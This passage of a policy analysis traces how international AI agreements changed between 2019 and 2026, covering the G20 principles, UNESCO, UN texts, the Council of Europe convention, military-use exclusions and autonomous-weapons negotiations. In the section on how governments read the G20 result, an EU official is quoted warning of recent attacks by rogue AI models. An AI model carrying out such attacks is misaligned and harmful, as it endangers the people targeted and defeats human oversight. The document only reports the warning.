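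The weaker endorsement lasted about a year. On 22 July 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, digital economy ministers declared that they supported the G20 AI Principles, "including" both Section 1 and Section 2. In the text printed by Eye of Riyadh (2020), they added, "We each commit to advance the G20 AI Principles, in accordance with national priorities," and attached examples of national policies that did so. Japan was still promoting the principles. Its state minister spoke at the meeting about implementing them, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting (Video Conference)* (2020).

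The endorsement of Section 2 had grown stronger, and each member now had its own commitment. The phrase about national priorities partly offsets this, because a government can decide that a given principle is not a priority. Still, the same members had agreed to more than they had a year earlier, under a host that was not among the OECD's listed adherents.

### The OECD's revision of 2024

In May 2024 the OECD revised its principles, including the provisions on what AI actors should disclose and on overriding a system that misbehaves. There is no sign that the G20 updated its own annex to match. The Chapel Hill texts mention the "G20 AI Principles" but neither the OECD nor its revision.

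The G20 annex, for example, still lists traceability and risk management under the principle on safety, where the OECD had them until 2024. Eleven governments have therefore endorsed a newer version of the principles at the OECD and an older one at the G20. No one had to object to the newer version for this to happen, because the ministers copied the text without setting up a procedure for updating it. The gap will widen each time the OECD changes the principles again.

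### What the Chapel Hill texts put first

The G20's 2026 Innovation Ministerial Statement begins by recognising that emerging technologies can "unlock prosperity, enhance productivity, and expand opportunity". The 2019 principles also began with economic benefits, but the first principle, on inclusive growth, also covered reducing inequality and protecting the environment. The next four covered rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The 2026 statement instead continues with innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce training, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains.

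The ministers mention the older principles once, in the part on public services: "We acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles." This is clearly weaker than the 2020 wording, in which ministers supported the AI Principles and committed to advance them, but it doesn't repeal anything, and a government can still cite the 2019 annex. The AI Prosperity Objectives, nine aims on skills and jobs, describe the principles as "prior work". The Carolina Principles, a list of 24 policy aims, mention neither the 2019 principles nor AI itself, only "emerging technologies".

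Searching the four texts for a few phrases gives these counts:

| Phrase | AI Principles, 2019 | Ministerial Statement, 2026 | Carolina Principles, 2026 | Prosperity Objectives, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule of law | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Democratic values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fundamental freedoms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

UN documents often use the phrase "human rights and fundamental freedoms", but the ministers kept only "fundamental freedoms". They also changed who has to act. In 2019, AI actors were to respect human rights throughout a system's life. The Carolina Principles "respect and uphold members' commitments to fundamental freedoms". This wording refers to promises governments have already made and places no duty on companies.

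The only mention of safety in 2026 is in a passage on trade, which suggests AI could help countries compare each other's product test data. "Secure" and "trustworthy" appear often, but without the 2019 requirement that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use or foreseeable misuse.

The word "transparency" survived, but its meaning changed. In 2019 it meant that AI actors should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and give those it harms enough information to challenge the result. In the ministerial statement, ministers seek to improve transparency in supply chains through voluntary information sharing. Under the Carolina Principles, governments should be transparent in awarding research grants and buying technology, and should keep the regulatory path for new products "clear, stable, transparent, evidence-based, and predictable". Companies now receive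 the information more often than they disclose it. The closest provision to the 2019 duty is in the Prosperity Objectives, where ministers seek to promote "clear communication regarding the deployment of AI in the workplace".

The meaning of "accountability" changed in much the same way. The ministerial statement lists "transparent institutional accountability" among the conditions for using AI well in public services, and the Carolina Principles mention accountability for research grants. Neither text makes developers accountable for how an AI system works.

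Some of the 2019 recommendations to governments, by contrast, grew considerably.

| 2019 commitment | Nearest 2026 wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI actors respect human rights | Governments respect "fundamental freedoms" | Weakened |
| People can challenge an AI system's decision | None | Removed |
| AI systems are safe throughout their life | AI should be "secure and trustworthy" | Weakened |
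| AI actors are accountable | Public institutions are accountable | Weakened |
| Governments "consider" controlled testing | Governments aim to provide test sites, exemptions and faster approval of pilots | Strengthened |
| Governments train workers | Nine objectives on skills and careers | Strengthened |
| Governments support displaced workers | None | Removed |
| Governments "actively cooperate" on the principles | "Voluntary" cooperation that preserves national sovereignty | Weakened |

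In 2019, G20 ministers supported the principles for AI actors and only took note of the recommendations to governments. By 2026, the recommendations on helping industry had become the main content, and most of the principles for AI actors were reduced to a few adjectives.

This comparison is a little unfair to the Carolina Principles, which cover all new technologies and were not meant as a new version of the AI Principles. Ministers may also have seen no need to repeat an earlier text. But the ministerial statement and the Prosperity Objectives are largely about AI, and diplomats normally "reaffirm" an old commitment they want to preserve, as the G20's ministers did in 2020 with their human-centred approach to AI.

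### What the United States asked for

The third part of the Carolina Principles deals most directly with regulation. Under it, governments should "apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks", so a medical regulator, for instance, would handle medical AI. They should focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" and consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", meaning the benefits people miss while a technology is held back. The text adds "among other factors", but no clause calls for governments to weigh the harm of releasing a technology too early.

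All this suited the United States as host, but it had asked for more. As the meeting opened, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations for AI, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) pointed out that this would stop other countries from creating bodies that could write rules, without the United States having to propose its own.

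The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, describes the Carolina Principles as calling on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies, but the adopted texts contain no such clause. The closest passages are a preference for existing sector rules and a call for members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", though they may still take part in talks with other countries. A government could set up a new AI regulator and still comply with both.

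Another American demand appears to have softened. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told delegates that countries signing on would agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". The adopted text uses "focus" instead of "reserve". Reserving new regulation for novel matters rules it out for everything else, whereas focusing it on them only sets a priority. Kratsios may have been paraphrasing, so this is weaker evidence than the missing clause.

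David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, told the meeting that the United States would "really oppose" an "FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. The final texts don't rule out such an agency. They support faster approval for pilot projects, which assumes that some approval processes will continue. According to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026), Sacks also said that governments could consider more transparency requirements, disclosures and audits. The final texts make none of these a duty for AI developers, and the Americans' public statements do not fully explain that omission.

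The drafts aren't public, so it isn't clear whether other governments struck out the clause on new bodies or the hosts never formally proposed it. The European Union had reason to resist because it had already built the kind of oversight Washington was arguing against. Under consensus, members who want more regulation can limit a deregulatory text, just as a reluctant government can limit a text on safety.

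The Carolina Principles use "where appropriate" four times, introduce every list with "We aim to" and ask governments to apply the whole text "in a flexible manner". Such qualifiers can excuse a government from making AI safer, but here they also excuse it from deregulating, so the EU could sign without repealing any of its AI Act.

### How governments read the result

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the outcome "a historic moment of unity" and said it would give entrepreneurs "the confidence to invest in their ideas". His department summarised the Carolina Principles as a call to fund research, help new products reach the market and enable "trusted technology adoption". The department does not claim in that summary that members agreed to avoid new AI bodies.

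Canada had planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". The Carolina Principles include public trust as a way to "support broad, beneficial adoption and commercial deployment", but they do not include safety. It is unknown whether Canada secured the reference to trust or the American draft already had it.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said after the meeting that the EU was eager to encourage innovation. She also warned of new threats, particularly recent attacks by rogue AI models, and said governments should prepare for them together. The text the EU had accepted did not include this joint preparation. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she said.

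China joined the consensus but had different complaints about AI policy. Earlier that week, a social media account affiliated with its state broadcaster had accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology. If Beijing shares that view, it may not have minded the absence of safety rules from the G20 text, and the language on sovereignty probably suited it. Xi Jinping's essay in Global Governance Media's collection of leaders' articles, *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", which is a more ambitious aim than anything agreed at Chapel Hill.

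Later in September, the two governments returned to AI safety outside the G20, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel between their countries on the subject (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

### Why the number of members cannot explain the change

In 2019 the G20 consisted of 19 countries and the European Union. The African Union has since joined, and the United States excluded South Africa from the 2026 meetings. If every other member took part, there were 20 potential objectors in 2026, as in 2019. Under the earlier model, in which states' acceptance limits are random, the expected strength of a clause is therefore 0.048 in both years.

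South Africa's absence may have made some difference, because it ran the G20's AI task force in 2025. The Institute for Security Studies calls its exclusion an "unprecedented breach of G20 protocol", since members should decide on membership by consensus. But one absence among 20 members can't explain the loss of commitments on human rights, disclosure to users and developers' accountability, especially as most of the remaining governments had accepted all three in 2019.

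The position of the United States changed far more. Under President Trump, it adhered to the OECD text in 2019 and joined the G20 consensus that June. Trump was president again when a US Treasury spokesman named economic growth, deregulation and energy abundance as the "key pillars" of the country's 2026 G20 presidency, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The United States had once accepted the principles but had become one of the most reluctant governments, and Underdal's law predicts a weaker text in that situation.

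As host in 2026, the United States also controlled the draft. In 2019 Japan could offer ministers a finished OECD document, so anyone who disliked a sentence had to argue for removing it. In 2026 the burden of arguing fell on those who wanted to restore the old sentences. Reluctance and control of the draft changed together, so this one case can't show how much each mattered.

The earlier prediction that clauses are most at risk when they move to a different forum also needs adjusting, because governments can stop using old wording within one forum too. The 2019 annex stayed in place, but ministers at Chapel Hill used different wording.

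Governments that preferred the older principles could have withheld consensus, but they had little reason to, since blocking the new text would not have strengthened the 2019 annex, which signing did not cancel. They also had other issues to negotiate with the United States, which was in a trade war with Canada and was using tariffs to press the EU to loosen its digital rules. One delegate told reporters in 2025 that countries could at worst "lay low" during the American presidency and resume their work afterwards.

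### The Miami summit

G20 ministers normally send their texts to the leaders. In 2019 the leaders welcomed the AI Principles at Osaka within weeks. The Carolina Principles are due for formal adoption at the summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. As of 5 December the outcome was still open. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, had one more negotiating session scheduled for 10 to 12 December, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026).

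The year's other meetings had mixed results. The Lowy Institute reports that energy ministers agreed on four texts, while trade ministers failed to agree on forced labour or excess industrial capacity. Foreign ministers, divided over Ukraine and the US-Iran conflict, ended their Atlanta meeting on 31 October without a joint communiqué, according to 王's *G20-Außenministertreffen endet ohne gemeinsames Kommuniqué* (2026). Vladimir Putin is not expected in Miami, and The Miami Focal's *Putin to Skip G20 Summit in Doral, Russia Sends Lavrov* (2026) reports that his foreign minister will lead the Russian delegation. AI is one of the easier subjects on the agenda because ministers have already agreed on the wording, but a dispute over Ukraine could still block the declaration that would endorse it.

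If leaders do issue a declaration, the verb they apply to the Carolina Principles will show how much weight they give them, and any mention of the 2019 principles will show whether "acknowledge" was a lasting downgrade. Britain holds the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has contributed an essay, "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda", to the same pre-summit collection. Britain will write next year's first draft while the United States keeps its veto, which should help to separate the effect of American reluctance from that of American drafting.

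## How civilian AI agreements came to exclude military use

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed AI law passed by any of the negotiating governments, exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, exempted only military systems. Member states added defence and national security while negotiating the Act, which became law in 2024.

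The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain how to read it, coverage depends on how a system is used, regardless of who built it. The Act therefore applies when a police force uses an image-recognition program it received from an army. If an army adopts a civilian program, the Act does not cover the army's use but still covers civilian use. A program sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply.

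According to the recitals, the Act exempts military use because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state and because public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. Some governments have separate rules for their own armed forces, which they bring to separate talks on military AI. But the Act contains no commitment on military use that European governments could have lost in negotiating a multilateral text.

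### Silence at the OECD

The OECD recommendation neither mentions military use nor excludes it. Read literally, its definition of AI actors includes a defence ministry that operates AI systems. When the G20 copied the OECD's ten items in 2019, it added nothing about military use.

The OECD's AI principles have no clause on military use, so people can dispute whether they apply to it. A critic of an army's targeting software can cite the principle that AI actors should respect human rights, and the government can reply that defence is outside an economic organisation's remit. An explicit exclusion settles the dispute in the government's favour, so a later text that contains one can be weaker on military use than the OECD's.

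### What changed between UNESCO's drafts

UNESCO's text became weaker on weapons and stronger on two related subjects. The table compares the experts' two drafts, the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) and the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) that governments adopted.

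| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 | Outcome, September 2020 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI should "avoid conflict and violence" | Lists "weaponization" as an ethical issue | Lists "dual use" instead | Weakened |
| Life-and-death decisions | None | "Final human determination should apply" | Same rule, for more kinds of decision | Strengthened |
| Mass surveillance | None | None | AI "should not be used" for it | Strengthened |
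| Scope | Ethical issues related to AI | Same | Only issues within UNESCO's mandate | Weakened |

The experts themselves replaced the phrase about conflict and violence with a call to promote peace. The same revision added "weaponization" to a list of ethical issues that AI raises. By 2021, "security and policing, dual use" had replaced it. "Dual use" describes technology with both civilian and military applications, so the text still covers the subject but no longer names the making of weapons as a problem. The loss is small, because the list never required anyone to do anything. The adopted text also gained an aim of "stimulating the peaceful use of AI systems", which is similarly vague.

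The clause on life-and-death decisions had more substance, and it became broader. The September 2020 text required a human to make the final decision in scenarios that "involve" life and death. The 2021 text covers scenarios that "may involve" life and death, along with decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. It also adds the sentence "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The words "as a rule" allow exceptions without naming any. In its commentary *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), the digital-rights group Global Partners Digital welcomed the new sentence but judged it too weak. The group wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights.

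Neither sentence mentions soldiers or hospitals, so the rule appears to apply to both. But the first paragraph of the adopted text now limits the whole recommendation to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate". UNESCO's constitution gives it a role in peace and security through education, science and culture. A government that wants the recommendation to cover autonomous weapons can point to the word "peace", and one that doesn't can reply that UNESCO has no authority over armies. Both could accept the text without settling whether it covers those weapons.

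The ban on mass surveillance is more surprising, because governments that run large surveillance systems, including China's, allowed it to pass by consensus. They had some protection because the negotiators added "on a voluntary basis" to the paragraph asking states to apply the recommendation. Neither 2020 draft contained those words, and Global Partners Digital reports that many states stressed during the talks that the recommendation was voluntary. This looks like the trade Abbott and Snidal describe, in which states give up legal force in exchange for content. It also fits the prediction drawn from Fearon.

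### "Non-military" in the Global Digital Compact

The United Nations' Global Digital Compact states the exclusion in its text. The zero draft, published in April 2024, used the term "non-military" only once, in a paragraph proposing an annual dialogue about AI that would promote standards on "non-military AI safety". The draft did not apply this limit to the rest of the compact, which also deals with internet access, data and human rights online.

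By July 2024, the restriction to non-military uses applied to the whole Global Digital Compact. The zero draft had stated that the compact "sets out the objectives, commitments, and actions we undertake to achieve this goal". The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) ends the equivalent sentence with "in the non-military domain". The co-facilitators circulated Rev 3 under a silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless a state objects by a deadline, and the adopted compact keeps the phrase.

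The change most likely came in Rev 2, dated 26 June. *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*, a summary by the online digital policy observatory Digital Watch, lists references to the "non-military domain" among that draft's new elements. Digital Watch's summary of the previous draft, *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*, mentions no such limit. This omission is weaker evidence than the listing, because a summary can leave things out.

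The public record doesn't identify the government that asked for the phrase, but the wording probably came from the American-sponsored General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which applies only to AI systems "in the non-military domain". Other wording in the compact evidently came from the same resolution, which lists 11 stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The compact's zero draft named only design, development and deployment, but United Nations drafters had put all 11 stages into Rev 3.

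Like the United States, China excluded military use from its resolution on AI capacity-building, adopted on 1 July 2024. The two countries with the most advanced AI industries had both chosen this limit, so it would have been odd for either to object when the compact included it too.

### Which draft limited the 2025 resolution

The compact called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and in 2025 the General Assembly negotiated a resolution to set them up. Two accounts differ on when the draft resolution first excluded military use. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written between the second and third revisions, reports that the second revision limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military applications. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the limit as new in the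 third revision.

United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) contains no military exclusion. This outline preceded the drafts, which are all titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025; Rev 2 cited here). The operative paragraphs of the zero draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced in its comments (ICC, 2025), also contain no military exclusion.

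| Draft | Date in 2025 | What the "non-military" wording limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper | 28 February | Nothing | United Nations |
| Zero draft, operative paragraphs | 19 March | Nothing | ICC |
| Rev 2 | 4 June | The commitments in the Global Digital Compact | United Nations |
| Rev 3 | 24 June | The resolution | United Nations |
| Rev 4 | 17 July | The resolution and the activities of the panel and dialogue | United Nations |

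The phrase therefore appeared in Rev 2, but only in a description of the compact. Rev 3 was the first draft to limit the resolution itself, stating that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. Rev 4 changed "focuses on" to "limited to" and extended the limit to the work of the panel and dialogue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the final resolution, keeps the Rev 4 wording almost exactly. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August.

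Global Partners Digital's argument was reasonable, although the text did not yet state the limit explicitly. The compact's commitments were all in the non-military domain, and creating the panel and dialogue was one of them. A careful lawyer could therefore have inferred the limit from Rev 2, or from the compact alone. On that reading, Rev 3 and Rev 4 only spelled out an existing limit. But under Rev 3 a panel member might still have argued that the limit applied to the resolution and not to the panel's choice of research topics, an argument that Rev 4 ruled out.

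Again, the documents don't show who wanted the change. The co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain, sent out Rev 2 with a letter (United Nations, 2025) saying they had used member states' edits and their own compromise proposals, but they named no governments. The G77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, refused to support Rev 2, but the objections reported by Global Partners Digital were about help for developing countries and the primacy of governments, not this change.

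Campaigners had asked for something close to the opposite of a military exclusion. Seven organisations and three academics and policy experts signed ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter on the zero draft. They wanted both bodies' mandates to rest on human rights law, refugee law and international humanitarian law, which is the law of armed conflict. The adopted text mentions human rights and, in general terms, international law, but not humanitarian law, which would have fitted poorly with a clause excluding military AI.

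Unusually, the limit appears in the preamble, and no operative paragraph repeats it. A determined panel could argue that a preamble cannot restrict its work, although this would bring it into conflict with the Assembly that appoints it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention binds the states that ratify it, so its negotiators had more reason to care about exceptions. The Council's members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess risks, and provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights.

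Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. This follows the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. The negotiators had no power to decide otherwise, so the clause is weak evidence of how they bargained.

A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it may choose to. By contrast, the convention excludes defence activities for all parties. A state that uses the national security exemption must still follow international law, including its human rights obligations, and respect its democratic institutions. This condition adds few new duties, since existing human rights treaties bind the state anyway, but it does stop a government from citing the convention as permission to ignore those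 treaties.

The convention doesn't define national security interests, so each government initially decides what they include. The convention's phrase "related to" is also looser than the EU AI Act's "exclusively for". If a police force and an intelligence agency shared one facial-recognition system, the AI Act would still cover the police's use, but a government could try to argue that the whole system relates to national security and is therefore exempt from the convention.

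The other main dispute about scope was over whether to cover private companies. The United States wanted the convention to leave them out unless a state chose to include them, while the European Commission wanted them in. Under the resulting compromise, every party has to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party has to "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures".

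A party therefore can't ignore private developers, but the second option could require very little. The convention doesn't list the measures that qualify, so a government might rely on voluntary promises by companies and claim to have complied. It may also amend its declaration at any time. The first option would require little change from the EU, which already regulates companies through the AI Act. The second allowed the United States to sign on the first day, in September 2024, without promising a new law on private AI. As in Gilligan's model, parties can make different choices, and those choices are public, but it would still be hard to hold a government to a vague declaration.

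A further exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention also allows a rough version of the test proposed earlier, which follows the same governments from a non-binding text to a binding one. Nearly all the Council of Europe's members belonged to UNESCO in 2021, when it recommended that AI should not be used for mass surveillance and that machines should not normally make life-and-death decisions. The binding convention contains neither rule, and it exempts national security, where governments do much of their surveillance. Governments may have resisted the two rules, or few may have proposed them. The comparison is also imperfect because the United States, which did not belong to UNESCO at the time, strongly influenced the convention. Still, this is the pattern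 we would expect if governments accepted UNESCO's wording partly because it did not bind them.

### The case for leaving military use out

One argument for excluding military use is that diplomats who negotiate on internet access or education rarely know the law of armed conflict, and states have separate forums with military and legal experts. A weapons clause written without that expertise could conflict with work in those forums. This argument is persuasive only as long as they are addressing military AI. The 2025 resolution excludes military AI from the panel's activities but contains no request for another body to study it.

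The other argument is that excluding military use makes agreement on everything else possible, and the General Assembly's record is consistent with this. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024, the Global Digital Compact and the 2025 resolution all exclude military use, and all passed without a vote. The Assembly's three resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI between December 2023 and December 2024 each drew at least two votes against. If the Assembly had required consensus, any state that voted against a resolution could have blocked it.

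The comparison can't show that the exclusions were necessary, because nobody tested whether a civilian resolution with a military clause could win agreement. UNESCO's members agreed by consensus on a rule about life-and-death decisions without explicitly excluding armies, but the text was voluntary and included a mandate clause that each government could interpret for itself.

### What happens to dual-use systems

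Critics answer that AI doesn't divide neatly into civilian and military. Global Partners Digital warned in June 2025 that limiting the UN panel and dialogue to the civilian domain risked excluding many dual-use systems with clear implications for human rights. A language model that summarises medical records can also summarise intercepted messages, and software that counts cattle from a drone needs only modest changes to count soldiers. If a text covers only the civilian domain, someone has to decide whether such a system counts as civilian, and the government that uses it has an interest in how it is classified.

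How much AI use falls outside each agreement depends on how its exclusion is worded. The AI Act handles systems with both civilian and military uses best, because its exclusion depends on how a system is used and it has a rule for systems that move between civilian and military use in either direction. Even so, an army can retrain a civilian model for targeting and have no obligations under the Act for the new version. The Council of Europe's convention leaves a larger gap because it exempts activities "related to" national security, which could include border control or the monitoring of protests. The UN texts have no rule for systems with both civilian and military uses.

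That omission matters less at the UN than it would in a law, because the panel regulates nobody. It assesses research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and the 2025 resolution excludes AI "for military purposes", which is narrower than all AI that an army might use. The panel can presumably still report that a widely sold model makes unpredictable mistakes, and a defence ministry can read the report. It would have a much weaker mandate to examine an army's use of that model to choose targets. Armies already keep much of the evidence about such uses secret, and the exclusion removes one of the few international bodies that might have asked for it.

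## Negotiations on military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments have excluded military uses from their civilian AI agreements and negotiate over them in other forums. The United States has gathered signatures for its own declaration, and the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have produced three more texts. The UN General Assembly votes on the subject every year. In Geneva, the parties to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons are trying to agree on rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Some of these governments brought to the negotiations rules they already applied to their own forces.

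### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012, and the 2023 version is the first major update in a decade. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, annotated the revised version.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Department of Defense also requires a demonstration that the weapon is reliable and effective under realistic conditions,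 and requires any AI in it to be consistent with the department's ethical principles.

Autonomous weapons generally need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the armed forces receive them. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that laboratory work and early prototypes are exempt, and that the deputy secretary of defense can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need".

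The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. An operator does not have to control the weapon throughout an attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities from 2012 and that it helps the United States keep developing and buying autonomous weapons.

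The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, and who would be responsible if they hit something else.

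The directive therefore mostly governs who must approve a weapon. It bans no type of weapon outright, and the department can revise it without other countries' agreement. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision could weaken existing safeguards, including limits on where a weapon operates and a means of stopping it.

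### The nuclear clause in the Political Declaration

In February 2023 the United States published the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices. No other government had endorsed that version. After consulting possible partners, the United States issued a revised version in November 2023, which more than 45 states soon joined. By late 2024, 58 states had joined, not including China or Russia.

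| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans stay in control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | Absent | Removed |
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise "appropriate care" | Weakened |
| Compliance with the law of war | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews | "Appropriate steps", such as legal reviews | Weakened |
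| Training | Personnel understand what a system can and cannot do | Same, and training should reduce the risk of trusting the machine too readily | Strengthened |

The commitment on nuclear weapons disappeared as other states joined. The revised declaration gives no reason. A likely explanation is that most of the states Washington hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons. The clause required nothing of them, and some may have disliked endorsing a sentence that treats the use of nuclear weapons as an ordinary sovereign decision. Reluctance by a nuclear power is a less likely explanation, because the United States had proposed the clause itself and had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

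Later events support this explanation. The text of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, included the same commitment, with an added phrase stating that it did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. Sixty-one countries endorsed that text, more than had joined the declaration. Two months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that was new for China's government.

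In November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems with more than 110 votes in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A government may accept wording it drafted itself and still oppose a resolution on the same subject drafted by others, especially if the sponsors also want disarmament.

### The REAIM summits

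The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which differ from most of the negotiations described so far because no state can block the result. The hosts draft a text with the participants, and each government decides whether to endorse it.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements at or soon after the summit | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Russia (not invited), Israel |
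| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | China, Russia (not invited) |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 countries attending | United States, China |

The Hague text, which the United States and China both endorsed, mostly invited governments to develop national policies and keep talking. The Seoul text was more specific. It included the clause on nuclear weapons and others on keeping humans involved in the use of force, and China declined to endorse it. The A Coruña text had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight. The commitment to share information applied only where consistent with national security.

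The drop in endorsements resembles the tradeoff that Downs and colleagues described, in which an agreement loses members as it gets deeper, but the A Coruña principles are still non-binding and contain little that the American directive does not already require. Their content can hardly explain why the United States refused them after endorsing the Seoul text 17 months earlier. The administration that took office in January 2025 was withdrawing from or opposing many multilateral commitments. China had already stayed out of the Seoul text, so the loss of about 26 endorsements has more to do with the other states that attended and did not sign. Some of them may have seen little point in promising restraint when the largest military powers had not.

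A text that does not require consensus can keep its clauses when a powerful government declines to join. At A Coruña, the loss appeared in the list of signatures instead, so a comparison of the wording alone would miss it.

### What a majority can pass

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The full Assembly then votes on the committee's resolutions, with slightly different totals.

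| Committee vote | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the secretary-general | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Completion of the Geneva text, with a view to later negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Negotiations in Geneva | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The resolutions' requests became more demanding while support stayed about the same. This could not have happened under a consensus rule, because Russia opposed all of them. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the last two.

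In December 2024, the full Assembly passed a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, which covers uses such as planning and logistics as well as weapons. The vote was 159 in favour, with only Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life and asks states for their views, so it required little of them.

Voting also leaves a public record. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against the resolution on 29 October 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and China abstained.

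Even with so large a majority, the sponsors chose their wording carefully. The 2026 resolution called on the parties to the Geneva treaty to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". An "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Sponsors who need only a majority may still soften a text to win more votes, because a recommendation's weight depends mostly on the size of the vote.

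The Assembly could only recommend that the Geneva parties negotiate. Those parties decide by consensus, and they include every opponent of the resolution except North Korea.

### The guiding principles and the rolling text

The Geneva treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Parties extend it by adding protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The newest dates from 2003. Experts first met under the convention to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and the parties set up a formal expert group in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

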